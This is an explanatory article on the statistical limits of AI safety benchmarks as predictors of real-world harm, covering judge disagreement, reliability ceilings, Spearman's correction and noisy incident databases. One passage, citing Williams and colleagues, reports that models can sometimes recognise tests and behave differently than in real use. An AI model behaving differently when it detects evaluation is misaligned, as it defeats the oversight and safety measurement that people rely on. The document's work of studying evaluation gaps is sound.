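# Upper Bounds on How Well Safety Benchmarks Can Predict Real-World Harm

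## Benchmark scores, real-world outcomes and the link between them

A safety benchmark scores an AI model's safety using a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers publish these scores when they release a model, auditors draw on them when they advise on deployment, and regulators are building them into risk assessments. In each case the score serves as a kind of forecast, on the reasoning that a model that gives dangerous answers on the test will do more harm than its rivals once the public can use it. Checking that reasoning requires data on harm outside the test, and nobody has a complete count of that harm.

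### What a benchmark score consists of

Most safety benchmarks for language models test a model with a set of prompts, usually requests that a safe model should refuse. A judge, sometimes a person but more often a second language model, uses written instructions to label each response as harmful or not. The benchmark then combines the labels into one score, commonly the share of responses labeled harmful.

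Suppose one item asks for a text message that would trick a bank's customer into giving away a one-time passcode. The model replies with a warning about fraud, followed by a vague outline: pose as the bank, mention a problem with the account, ask for the code. The label depends on the judge's instructions. JailbreakBench, one of five public benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined, labels a response unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, so this reply would probably pass. HarmEval counts anything that raises an ethical concern as unsafe, so the reply would probably fail there. The HEx-PHI judge grades compliance with the request from 1 to 5, and might give the outline a 3. If a benchmark has 200 items and its judge labels 30 responses unsafe, the model scores 15%.

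A safety score depends on both the model and the procedure used to measure it, and the choice of judge matters a good deal in practice. Khan and Hadfield-Menell generated one set of responses from 13 open models and ran every benchmark's judge on it. For the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own judge labelled 97% of responses unsafe. StrongREJECT's judge, which looks for specific and convincing help, labelled about 45% unsafe, and JailbreakBench's judge labelled about 12% unsafe.

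Human judges do not settle what counts as harm either, because they can disagree. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree within their own field, and that he needed group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring their judgments closer together.

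### From score to recorded harm

Several steps lie between a score and any evidence of harm:

benchmark score → behaviour in use → harm → recorded harm

Behaviour in use is what the model does after release. Harm is what happens to people as a result, and recorded harm is the part that reaches a complaint, a court file, an incident database or a company's log of flagged conversations. A deployment outcome is anything a model does or causes in real use, including all three of these. A prediction based on a benchmark score can go wrong at each step from score to behaviour, from behaviour to harm, and from harm to recorded harm.

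*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives three reasons why test results may not match a model's behaviour in use. The tests may cover too few of the situations that people bring to a model. Their prompts are often extreme because testers chose them to provoke failures. And models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This is evidence that the tests are easy to recognise, but it does not by itself establish how much that recognition changes behaviour.

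**Behaviour to harm.** A model's failure rate on a type of request has to combine with the number of people who make that request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × how common the request is in real use

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of chatbot conversations to estimate how common each type of request is. On a benchmark, the model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful content, so its failure rate for hateful content was about twice as high. People also made hateful requests nearly three times as often. The estimated exposure is therefore about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hateful content. These estimates cover only bad responses, and whether anyone comes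 to harm depends on who reads the response, what they do with it and what else they could have found.

Yu and colleagues roughly estimate how often a model's copyright failures would lead to lawsuits. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of the copyright items in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They assume a platform receives 3.6 million queries a year and that about 1% of these are relevant attempts to get round the model's safeguards, which gives 36,000 attempts and about 216 failures. They then estimate that about 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation, so the platform would face roughly one lawsuit every two years, at an expected cost of about $10,000 a year. The inputs are loose, and Yu and colleagues offer the calculation only to illustrate scale. Still, anyone who judged the model by its lawsuits would find none in most years, even though it would fail about 200 times in each.

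### Correlation, reliability and two kinds of validity

To measure how well a benchmark predicts outcomes, a researcher computes the correlation between scores and outcomes, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely the two rise and fall together. If scores are plotted against outcomes, a correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relation.

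Reliability is the share of the variation in a single measure that reflects real differences and not measurement error, and it runs from 0 to 1. If a benchmark's scores for a group of models have a reliability of 0.8, 80% of the variance in those scores comes from real differences among the models. The rest is error, which might come from the sample of prompts, randomness in the responses or an inconsistent judge. A highly reliable benchmark can still be a poor test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time while leaving out much of what it ought to cover. For example, a benchmark with prompts only in English could rank models consistently but miss every failure in other languages.

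In psychology, the criterion is the outcome measure that a test is supposed to predict, and criterion validity is the strength of the relation between the test's scores and that criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the standard procedure, which is to give the test, obtain an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and compute the correlation. The study concerns predictive validity if the criterion is measured later, and concurrent validity if it is measured at about the same time. In the paper's example, an employer with no interest in blocks gives applicants a test with blocks because the score may predict something that does matter, such as job performance. Safety benchmarks are similar, because the public never reads a model's test answers, and those answers matter for what they may predict about harm in real use.

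Construct validity, by contrast, concerns whether a test measures the concept it names. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for AI evaluation on this difference, starting from the claim that someone wants to make with a score. The claim may be about a criterion, which people can observe directly, or a construct, an abstract quality that they can only infer. A policy brief from the same research group, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), uses arithmetic as its example. A test of arithmetic accuracy is good evidence for the criterion claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but very weak evidence for the construct claim that the model is intelligent.

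The evidence a claim needs depends on its type. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that criterion validity matters most for a claim about a criterion other than the one the test measures. For a claim about a construct, they ask for further evidence that the scores agree with other measures of the same concept and do not simply follow some unrelated quality. In safety, "models with lower unsafe rates on this benchmark will have fewer flagged conversations per 100,000 after release" is a claim about a criterion. It could be true and useful even if nobody could say exactly what the benchmark measures. "This model is safe" is a claim about a construct, and no single correlation can establish it.

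Real-world harm is closer to a construct than to a criterion, so researchers have to compare benchmark scores with a proxy criterion, a measurable stand-in such as an incident count or a rate of labelled misbehaviour. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same problem in clinical psychology, where in some situations "the criterion is no more valid than the test". They imagine researchers who check a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist explains that one patient seemed easy-going, but that seeing him lean over to straighten a desk blotter swayed the rating. A low correlation with such ratings would be weak evidence against the test, because either measure could be at fault. The same is true when a safety benchmark's scores don't match the data in an incident database.

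### What the correlation runs across

A correlation also depends on the unit of analysis, which is what each row of the data represents. A row might be a model, a category of harm or a single conversation, and a benchmark that predicts outcomes well across one of these units can fail across another. In the invented example below, each cell gives the share of test responses that the judge labelled unsafe, followed by the number of flagged conversations per 100,000 after release.

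| Model | Privacy | Hate speech | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% / 12 | 13% / 42 | 38% / 72 | 18% / 42 |
| B | 5% / 6 | 15% / 36 | 40% / 66 | 20% / 36 |
| C | 7% / 12 | 17% / 42 | 42% / 72 | 22% / 42 |

In every row, both numbers rise from privacy to hate speech to fraud. The correlation is 0.96 across the nine cells but exactly zero across the three averages in the last column. Model A has the best average score and model C the worst, yet their users run into trouble equally often, and model B's users do so less often. A company could rely on this benchmark to decide which type of harm to monitor, but it would not help a customer choose a model, and the figure of 0.96 would mislead a customer who took it as a reason to buy model A.

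Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had held with an earlier OpenAI model, had the next model write a new reply at a given point, and used automated graders to estimate how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which they fixed the predictions before looking at the outcomes, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories.

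The two results are compatible because some kinds of misbehaviour remain far more common than others from one release to the next, which is enough to produce a high correlation across categories. It is harder to tell whether a new model is better or worse than the last. The method did help more where rates changed substantially, beating the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When Williams and colleagues used older public conversations instead of the company's own, the method identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Since people mostly use safety benchmarks to compare models, they usually need the correlation across models, which also has the fewest data points.

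### How much agreement is possible?

Safety benchmarks mostly do not measure anything close to harm, which makes the link between score and harm more important. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, so a mildly rude answer and a dangerous one can count the same. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. About 68% test isolated, single-turn exchanges, although people often use chatbots in long conversations. Only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks manually and ask readers to treat the counts as indicating trends.

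Their more basic criticism is that benchmarks have a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. A benchmark's designers first reduce an abstract idea such as safety to a set of prompts, and then reduce the model's responses to a number. Usually, nobody has checked how that number relates to events outside the test. Halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily mean that its users encounter half as much harm.

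The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. One study they cite found that models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, on medical use, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. These studies show that models with good scores can behave badly, but they do not measure how strongly scores and behaviour are related across many models. Even a loose relation matters, because companies and governments base release decisions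 partly on such tests.

The field probably needs better benchmarks, but a better benchmark cannot remove errors in the record of harm. Even a test that ranked models perfectly by the harm they cause would agree poorly with an incident count that missed most incidents, and missed more of them for some models than for others. Measurement error of this kind shrinks the observed correlation, and the reliabilities of the two measures set a ceiling on how high researchers can expect it to be. Researchers therefore need to estimate this ceiling before judging a benchmark by its correlation with recorded harm. A correlation of 0.4 would be disappointing if the ceiling were 0.9, but close to the best that could be expected if it were 0.45.

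## How measurement noise limits a correlation

The ceiling on a correlation follows from a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*. Earlier studies had failed to find a relation between simple laboratory tests and ratings of intelligence. According to *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014), Spearman reviewed those studies, ran five small ones of his own, and concluded that the low correlations were due more to poor measurement than to the underlying relation. He treated every observed score as a true score plus an error, estimated the size of the errors, and calculated what the correlation would have been without them.

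Karl Pearson, whose formula for the correlation coefficient is still standard, objected that Spearman's correction could produce values above 1, which no correlation can have. Spearman answered his critics in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910). The algebra is now in textbooks, but authors still disagree about what a value above 1 means.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a researcher has a safety score and a record of harm for each model in a group. Each number is the sum of two parts:

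benchmark score = true score + benchmark error

recorded outcome = true outcome + recording error

The true score is the average score a model would get if the researcher could repeat the benchmark endlessly with fresh prompts, responses and judgments. The true outcome is the same kind of average for the harm record. The error in any one measurement is the difference between it and the corresponding average.

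The derivation starts with the spread of the scores across models. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the two variances add up:

variance of scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the standard deviation of the true scores equals that of the observed scores multiplied by the square root of the reliability. The same holds for the outcomes.

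Next comes the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. Since each measure has two parts, the covariance between score and recorded outcome has four:

- true score with true outcome
- true score with recording error
- benchmark error with true outcome
- benchmark error with recording error

If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, the last three terms are zero, and the noisy measures have the same covariance as the true values.

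A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Noise leaves the top of that fraction alone and makes the bottom larger, so the correlation shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(benchmark reliability × criterion reliability)

This shrinking is attenuation. Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the ceiling, which is the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together.

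Studying more models does not reduce this shrinkage. George Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives a short version of the proof and adds that no increase in the number of observations can lessen the difference between the observed and the true correlation. A study of 500 models would estimate the shrunken correlation more precisely than a study of 50, but researchers have to measure each model with less noise to bring the correlation closer to its true value.

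### A worked example

In an invented example, a benchmark has a reliability of 0.80 and a harm record has a reliability of 0.36. The benchmark's unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models, so their variance is 100, of which 80 comes from real differences and 20 from error. The harm record counts flagged conversations per 100,000. Its standard deviation is 25, so its variance is 625, of which 225 comes from real differences and 400 from error.

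The ceiling on the observed correlation is √(0.80 × 0.36), or 0.54. If the true correlation is 0.50, the covariance is 0.50 × 8.9 × 15, or about 67, where 8.9 and 15 are the standard deviations of the true values. Dividing by the product of the observed standard deviations, 10 and 25, gives an expected observed correlation of 0.27. A researcher who found 0.27 might well dismiss the benchmark as a poor predictor, although the true correlation is nearly twice as high.

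The table gives the ceiling for other combinations.

| Criterion reliability | Benchmark reliability 0.60 | Benchmark reliability 0.80 | Benchmark reliability 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

With a criterion reliability of 0.36, a benchmark with no measurement error could be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.60, even if its true correlation with the outcome were perfect. Removing all error from the benchmark therefore raises the ceiling by 0.06, while improving the harm record's reliability from 0.36 to 0.64 raises it by 0.18. *A standard for test reliability in group research* makes the general point that raising a measure's reliability beyond 0.80 has only a limited effect on results, because the square root rises more slowly at higher values. For a benchmark that is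 already fairly consistent, improving the record of harm is usually more worthwhile.

### Agreement with the record and agreement with harm

The ceiling limits how well a benchmark can agree with a noisy record of harm. It does not limit how well the benchmark can agree with harm itself. Suppose that the true part of the harm record really is harm. The correlation between the benchmark's scores and harm then suffers only from the benchmark's own errors:

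correlation with harm = true correlation × √(benchmark reliability)

For the example, this gives the following values.

| True correlation | Expected correlation with the record | Correlation with harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

However good the benchmark is, its correlation with the record (middle column) can't be expected to exceed 0.54. Its correlation with harm (right-hand column) can be higher. For example, a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.80 has a correlation of 0.43 with the record and 0.72 with harm. The ceiling of 0.54 therefore means that benchmarks can explain at most about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in the record, not in harm itself.

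Psychologists who study hiring call the figure in the right-hand column "operational validity." Oswald and Converse describe it as the correlation between a predictor in practical use and the criterion, with the criterion's measurement error removed. To estimate it, a researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability alone: 0.27 ÷ 0.60 = 0.45. This correction is the more useful one for anyone who relies on benchmark scores. An employer cares how well an applicant will do the job, not about a supervisor's error-prone rating of the work, but still has to decide using a test score that contains errors. A company choosing between AI models is in the same position.

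### Why the correction does not improve a forecast

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling corrects for both sets of errors and recovers the true correlation: 0.27 ÷ 0.54 = 0.50. This figure overstates how well the benchmark can predict harm in practice, because forecasters still have to use noisy scores.

Suppose a model scores 10 percentage points worse than average. The best straight-line forecast is the correlation, times the ratio of the two standard deviations, times those 10 points:

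0.27 × (25 ÷ 10) × 10 ≈ 6.7

The forecast is about 6.7 more flagged conversations per 100,000 than average. Using the corrected correlation of 0.50 in the same calculation would give 12.5, nearly double. That would be wrong for both the model's recorded rate and its true rate, because recording errors average out to zero and 6.7 is therefore the best forecast of both. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook on hiring tests, warns against using the corrected correlation instead of the uncorrected one to predict one variable from another. Even the correct forecast is not very precise. A guess at a model's recorded rate would typically be off by 25 without the benchmark and by about 24 with it.

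The psychologist Paul Muchinsky set out several cautions of this kind in a 1996 article on the correction. Schumacker and Muchinsky (1996), in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, summarise them:

- The correction does not change the quality of the measures or their predictive power.
- Corrected and uncorrected correlations are not directly comparable.
- Corrected correlations are not suitable for testing statistical hypotheses.
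- The correction is no substitute for precise measurement.
- It does show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated.

Comparing a corrected correlation with an uncorrected one can rank benchmarks in the wrong order. Suppose the developers of one benchmark report a corrected correlation of 0.50 with a harm record, and the developers of another report an uncorrected correlation of 0.35 with the same record. The first benchmark looks better, but if its uncorrected correlation is 0.27, the second predicts the record better.

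Muchinsky's last point is the main reason to do the division. If a correlation falls far below its ceiling, the benchmark probably measures mostly something else, and its designers should reconsider what they test. The correction can settle this only if its assumptions hold and there are enough data.

### What the formula assumes

**The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent.** A shared judge can break this assumption. If one language model labels both the test responses and the real conversations, and it is too strict with a particular model's writing style, that model looks worse on both measures. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 between the two sets of errors would raise the expected correlation from 0.27 to 0.38. Dividing by the ceiling would then give 0.70 instead of the correct 0.50, so the correction would magnify the mistake. Errors can also be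 negatively correlated. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, work through both cases for laboratory data and show that correlated errors can reverse the sign of a correlation. Careful researchers try to rule out such errors when they design a study. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Spearman's correction to language-model evaluations, does this by taking the two measures from separate sets of documents.

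**The correction formula assumes that errors are independent of the true values.** This holds more or less automatically if the true outcome is defined as the average over endless repetitions, but that definition includes any consistent bias in the true outcome. Suppose one company's app has no button for reporting bad responses, so the record misses most of the harm its model causes. Repeating the count would give the same low number every time, and the formula would treat that number as the model's true outcome. The record could be highly reliable but badly wrong, and the correction wouldn't fix it because it adjusts only for random fluctuation. The true outcome can instead be defined as harm itself, whatever the record shows. *Classical Measurement Errors* explains that it is then an assumption that errors average to zero and are unrelated to the true values. That assumption has to be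 justified.

The usual reading of the ceiling assumes a straight-line relation between the true unsafe rate and harm, because the true correlation can't otherwise be 1. The algebra works without this assumption. Suppose five models have true unsafe rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and harm doubles at each step. The benchmark ranks the models perfectly, yet the correlation between the true values is only 0.93. With the reliabilities in the example, a researcher could expect to observe a correlation of at most 0.50, slightly below the ceiling of 0.54. Using ranks avoids the problem, but the formula is then only approximate. Outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a lawsuit, also limit the correlation.

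**The reliabilities fit the use.** A reliability is specific to a measure, a group of models and a way of repeating the measurement. Suppose the benchmark's 0.80 came from a mixed group of old and new models, and a researcher applies the benchmark to a handful of similar recent ones. The error variance is still 20, but if the variance from real differences between models has fallen from 80 to 20, the reliability is 0.50 and the ceiling drops from 0.54 to 0.42. Asking the same 200 questions again captures the randomness in the responses, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. A reliability calculated across test items does not apply to a correlation calculated across models.

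Errors in the reliability estimates cause errors in the corrected correlation. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used the correction to compare language models with human questionnaire data, and found that the corrected results were sensitive to the low reliability of short questionnaires. The paper states that its conclusion depends on trustworthy reliability estimates.

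### Small samples and correlations above 1

The ceiling limits the correlation that a study would approach as it added more models. A single study can exceed it by chance. Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, as before, and a study covers 20 models whose scores and outcomes have roughly bell-shaped distributions. The expected correlation is 0.27, but 95% of such studies would find a correlation between about −0.20 and 0.64. Roughly 1 in 11 would exceed the ceiling of 0.54. If the true correlation were 1, about half would.

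Real measurements show the same scatter. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde used repeated laboratory readings of two chemical signals in five samples of fish extract. The correlation calculated from one randomly chosen reading per sample could fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Averaging several readings narrowed the range considerably, but with only five samples it stayed wide. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports correlations from 1,000 subsamples of psychological test data at each of several levels of reliability. At low reliability, the correlations were too low on average, but individual results spread out around that average.

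When an observed correlation exceeds the ceiling, the corrected correlation exceeds 1. In the example, an observed correlation of 0.62 would be corrected to 0.62 ÷ 0.54 = 1.15, the kind of result Pearson objected to. Schumacker and Muchinsky interpret such a value as a sign that measurement error is not randomly distributed, and advise reporting it as 1.0. Saccenti and colleagues attribute it to sampling error, which the correction enlarges along with the correlation. Either can be the cause, and so can a reliability estimate that is too low. A value of 1.15 would be good evidence that the two measures share errors if it came from thousands of observations and well-established reliabilities, but chance is enough to explain it in a study of 20 models.

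The correction is less reliable when the reliabilities are themselves estimated, because a small estimate makes the divisor small. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two scores for how hard a training image is for a model to learn, within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. Each score was an average over two training runs. The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of this may come from shared errors, since both scores used the same runs. But in simulations of 50 units with random noise, where each measure had a reliability of 0.1, more than 60% of the corrected values were also above 1 in absolute value. Li and Ni prove that the correction's average squared error is infinite under fairly general conditions, even if researchers estimate the reliabilities from separate data, because an estimated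 reliability can always fall close enough to zero to produce an extremely large corrected value. The problem shrinks quickly as reliability and the number of units grow.

Reporting impossible values as 1.0 keeps them within bounds but does not make them accurate. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, with 50 units, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, capping the corrected values at 1 and −1 gave an average squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation. A corrected value of 1.0 from a small study is therefore poor evidence of a perfect relation, and it helps to know whether the value was 1.0 before capping.

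Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of their plausible range, which keeps the correction small. With 500 simulated units and reliabilities of 0.2, this cut the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. They also simulated a case close to the worked example here, with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. Their rule left the correlation uncorrected in 42% of those runs, and its error was no lower than that of the uncorrected correlation.

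Fifty models would be a large study of safety benchmarks. At that size, a researcher is probably better off reporting the observed correlation next to the estimated ceiling, with a range of uncertainty, than dividing one by the other and reporting only the result. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives a cautious method for calculating such a range for the corrected correlation, and it performs much better in small samples than the usual methods. The range may be too wide to be useful. With reliabilities of 0.2, one type of interval that Li and Ni tested averaged about 1.9 wide, nearly the full range from −1 to 1.

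## What stands in for real-world harm

A record of harm can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing, and correcting for random error will not reveal this. Psychologists who study hiring call this the criterion problem and have worked on it for about a century. The outcome an employer cares about is too broad to observe, so researchers have to check a hiring test against something narrower.

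### The criterion problem

The unobservable outcome is usually called the "ultimate criterion", a term from Thorndike's *Personnel selection* (1949), a textbook on employment tests. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), Thorndike used it for everything that a programme of choosing or training people is ultimately meant to achieve. For a safety benchmark, the ultimate criterion is all the harm that a model causes, including harm that nobody notices or traces back to the model.

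Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, describes how psychologists in the early twentieth century looked for tests that would predict obvious problems for employers, such as accidents and staff turnover. By mid-century there were hundreds of such studies, and it was becoming clear that researchers had taken far more care over the tests than over the outcome measures, or criteria. Critics accused them of using whatever measure was most readily available. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed 75 years of this work and noted that nearly all the field's pioneers had addressed the issue. The problem has no clean solution because, as Gottfredson points out, researchers can check a test against a criterion but usually have nothing to check the criterion against.

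A proxy's relevance is the share of variation in real-world harm that it accounts for, which is the square of its correlation with that harm. If a record of harm has a correlation of 0.5 with harm itself, its relevance is 25%.

Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, classified the ways a proxy can go wrong. Criterion deficiency is the part of the ultimate criterion that the proxy leaves out. Criterion contamination is variation in the proxy that comes from something other than the ultimate criterion. Military training grades, which the US armed services long used to check their aptitude tests, had both faults. According to the National Research Council, the grades came largely from written tests, so they could leave out skill with equipment and depend too heavily on verbal ability. An aptitude test with a lot of reading could predict these grades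 well without predicting performance in the field.

Brogden and Taylor's list has two more entries. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a summary by the field's professional society, calls them scale unit bias and distortion. Scale unit bias occurs when the units of a measure are unequal, as when an incident count records a death and an offensive post as one incident each. Distortion occurs when researchers combine several elements with the wrong weights, as when they add privacy complaints to fraud losses.

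Random noise is less harmful than these faults when choosing between benchmarks. Noise in the record shrinks every benchmark's correlation by the same factor, so with enough data the best benchmark still has the highest correlation. Gottfredson likewise points out that a less reliable criterion leads to the same choice of job tests as a more reliable one, provided both measure the same type of performance. An irrelevant record can favour the wrong benchmark, and collecting more data makes that choice look more certain without correcting it.

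A record that misses most harm can still be relevant. If it misses 99% of the harm from every model, each count is about a hundredth of the true figure, and dividing every figure by 100 leaves a correlation unchanged, although small counts are noisier. Coverage that differs between models can distort the correlation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

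Suppose two models cause the same amount of harm. If half of the first model's harmful events get through each of these six filters, about 1.6% reach the database. If 60% of the second model's events get through each filter, perhaps because journalists watch its developer more closely, about 4.7% reach the database. The second model then looks about three times as harmful as the first.

### The available proxies

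Researchers have five main kinds of evidence about harm after release.

| Proxy | What it counts | What it misses | Main sources of noise | Harm per use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Events in news stories and public submissions | Slow, private or widely spread harm; much harm outside English-language media | Duplicates, press attention, editors' decisions | No |
| Reports that laws require | Events that meet a legal definition | Lesser harm; companies outside the law | Very small counts; differing readings of the definition | Not by themselves |
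| User complaints | Problems that users notice and report | Harm to other people; harmful help that the user wanted | Who complains, and how easy it is | Only if the company adds usage data |
| Labelled production traffic | Conversations that a judge labels as misbehaviour | What happened after the conversation | Errors by the judge | Yes |
| Controlled trials | Differences between people randomly assigned to use a model or not | Rare, severe or slow harm; most deliberate misuse | Small numbers of participants | Yes |

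Press reports are the easiest of these for outsiders to get. Labelled traffic is closer to what a benchmark measures, but usually only the company has it.

### Why incident counts rise

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from the public, and human editors decide what to include. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Editors continue to add incidents to earlier years, so the totals change. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to collect news stories in many languages and sorts them with language models. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025.

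Both databases show a sharp rise, but both depend on news coverage, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that the databases index similar public reports by different methods. A small group also supplies much of the AIID's material. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

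An incident count depends on how often people report harm, how much they use AI, and how much harm each use causes. Only harm per use is a property of the model and the way people use it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm per use in two cases. One covers US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They defined a harmful outcome as a response that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The other covers driverless cars on US roads and crashes that involved injury or property damage.

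| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |
| Driverless miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

In both cases, total harm rose while harm per use fell. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the technology had become more dangerous.

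The evidence is much better for cars than for chatbots. Crash counts come from a regulator, although some crashes appear in more than one report. The chatbot estimates apply figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. They also use OpenAI's failure rates on "challenging" conversations, which may be higher than the rates on ordinary conversations. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, the conclusion that use had grown and harm per use had fallen held in 91% of runs for cars and 59% for chatbots.

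In the same case, little of this behaviour reached a database. A search of the AIID found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, compared with an estimated 4 million harmful responses in 2025. Six of the 12 entries described individual people. Three described safety tests that had drawn bad responses from a chatbot, so test results had entered a record of real-world harm. This direct contamination could make a benchmark's agreement with the record look better than it is. The other three were broad stories about a pattern of behaviour, and two of them accounted for nearly all of an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

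It is still an open question whether to count such a story as one incident or 100,000. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask when one incident ends and another begins, and how to count harm that a single model spreads across many people. Definitions also differ, since the AIID includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD defines an incident by harm that has happened and lists hazards separately. AIM groups stories within a four-day window, so it can count the same event again if newspapers return to it months later. For the self-harm question, AIM returned 77 matches for 2025, and three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories.

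Publicity can distort comparisons between companies as well. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studies public responses to AI incidents and argues that corporate denial blocks or delays information that regulators, courts and the public need. Two companies that caused the same amount of harm could therefore have different incident counts if one admits its failures and the other denies them.

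Harm from crime is also hard to measure, because attackers do not disclose which model they used and their failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. In the industry reports they consulted, total breaches in the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 in a year while breaches attributed to large organisations fell from 117 to 50, but the mix of organisations that supply data to those reports changes every year.

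### How well people agree on incidents

People may classify the same report differently. Mengesha and colleagues asked small groups to decide whether database entries matched a defined type of harm. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.56 on driverless-car injuries and 0.68 on chatbots. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with the people somewhat better than they agreed with each other, at 0.69 and 0.81. This comparison is rough because there were only three raters on one topic and four on the other. On the narrower question of whether the harmful event had occurred in the driverless-car entries, however, the model's agreement with people was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people.

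*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), an earlier study that develops a classification for AI security incidents, found a larger gap between people and a model. Three of its authors labelled five incidents. Their labels overlapped by 0.71 on average, where 1 means identical sets of labels, and they disagreed most about the type of harm. ChatGPT's labels overlapped with theirs by about 0.55.

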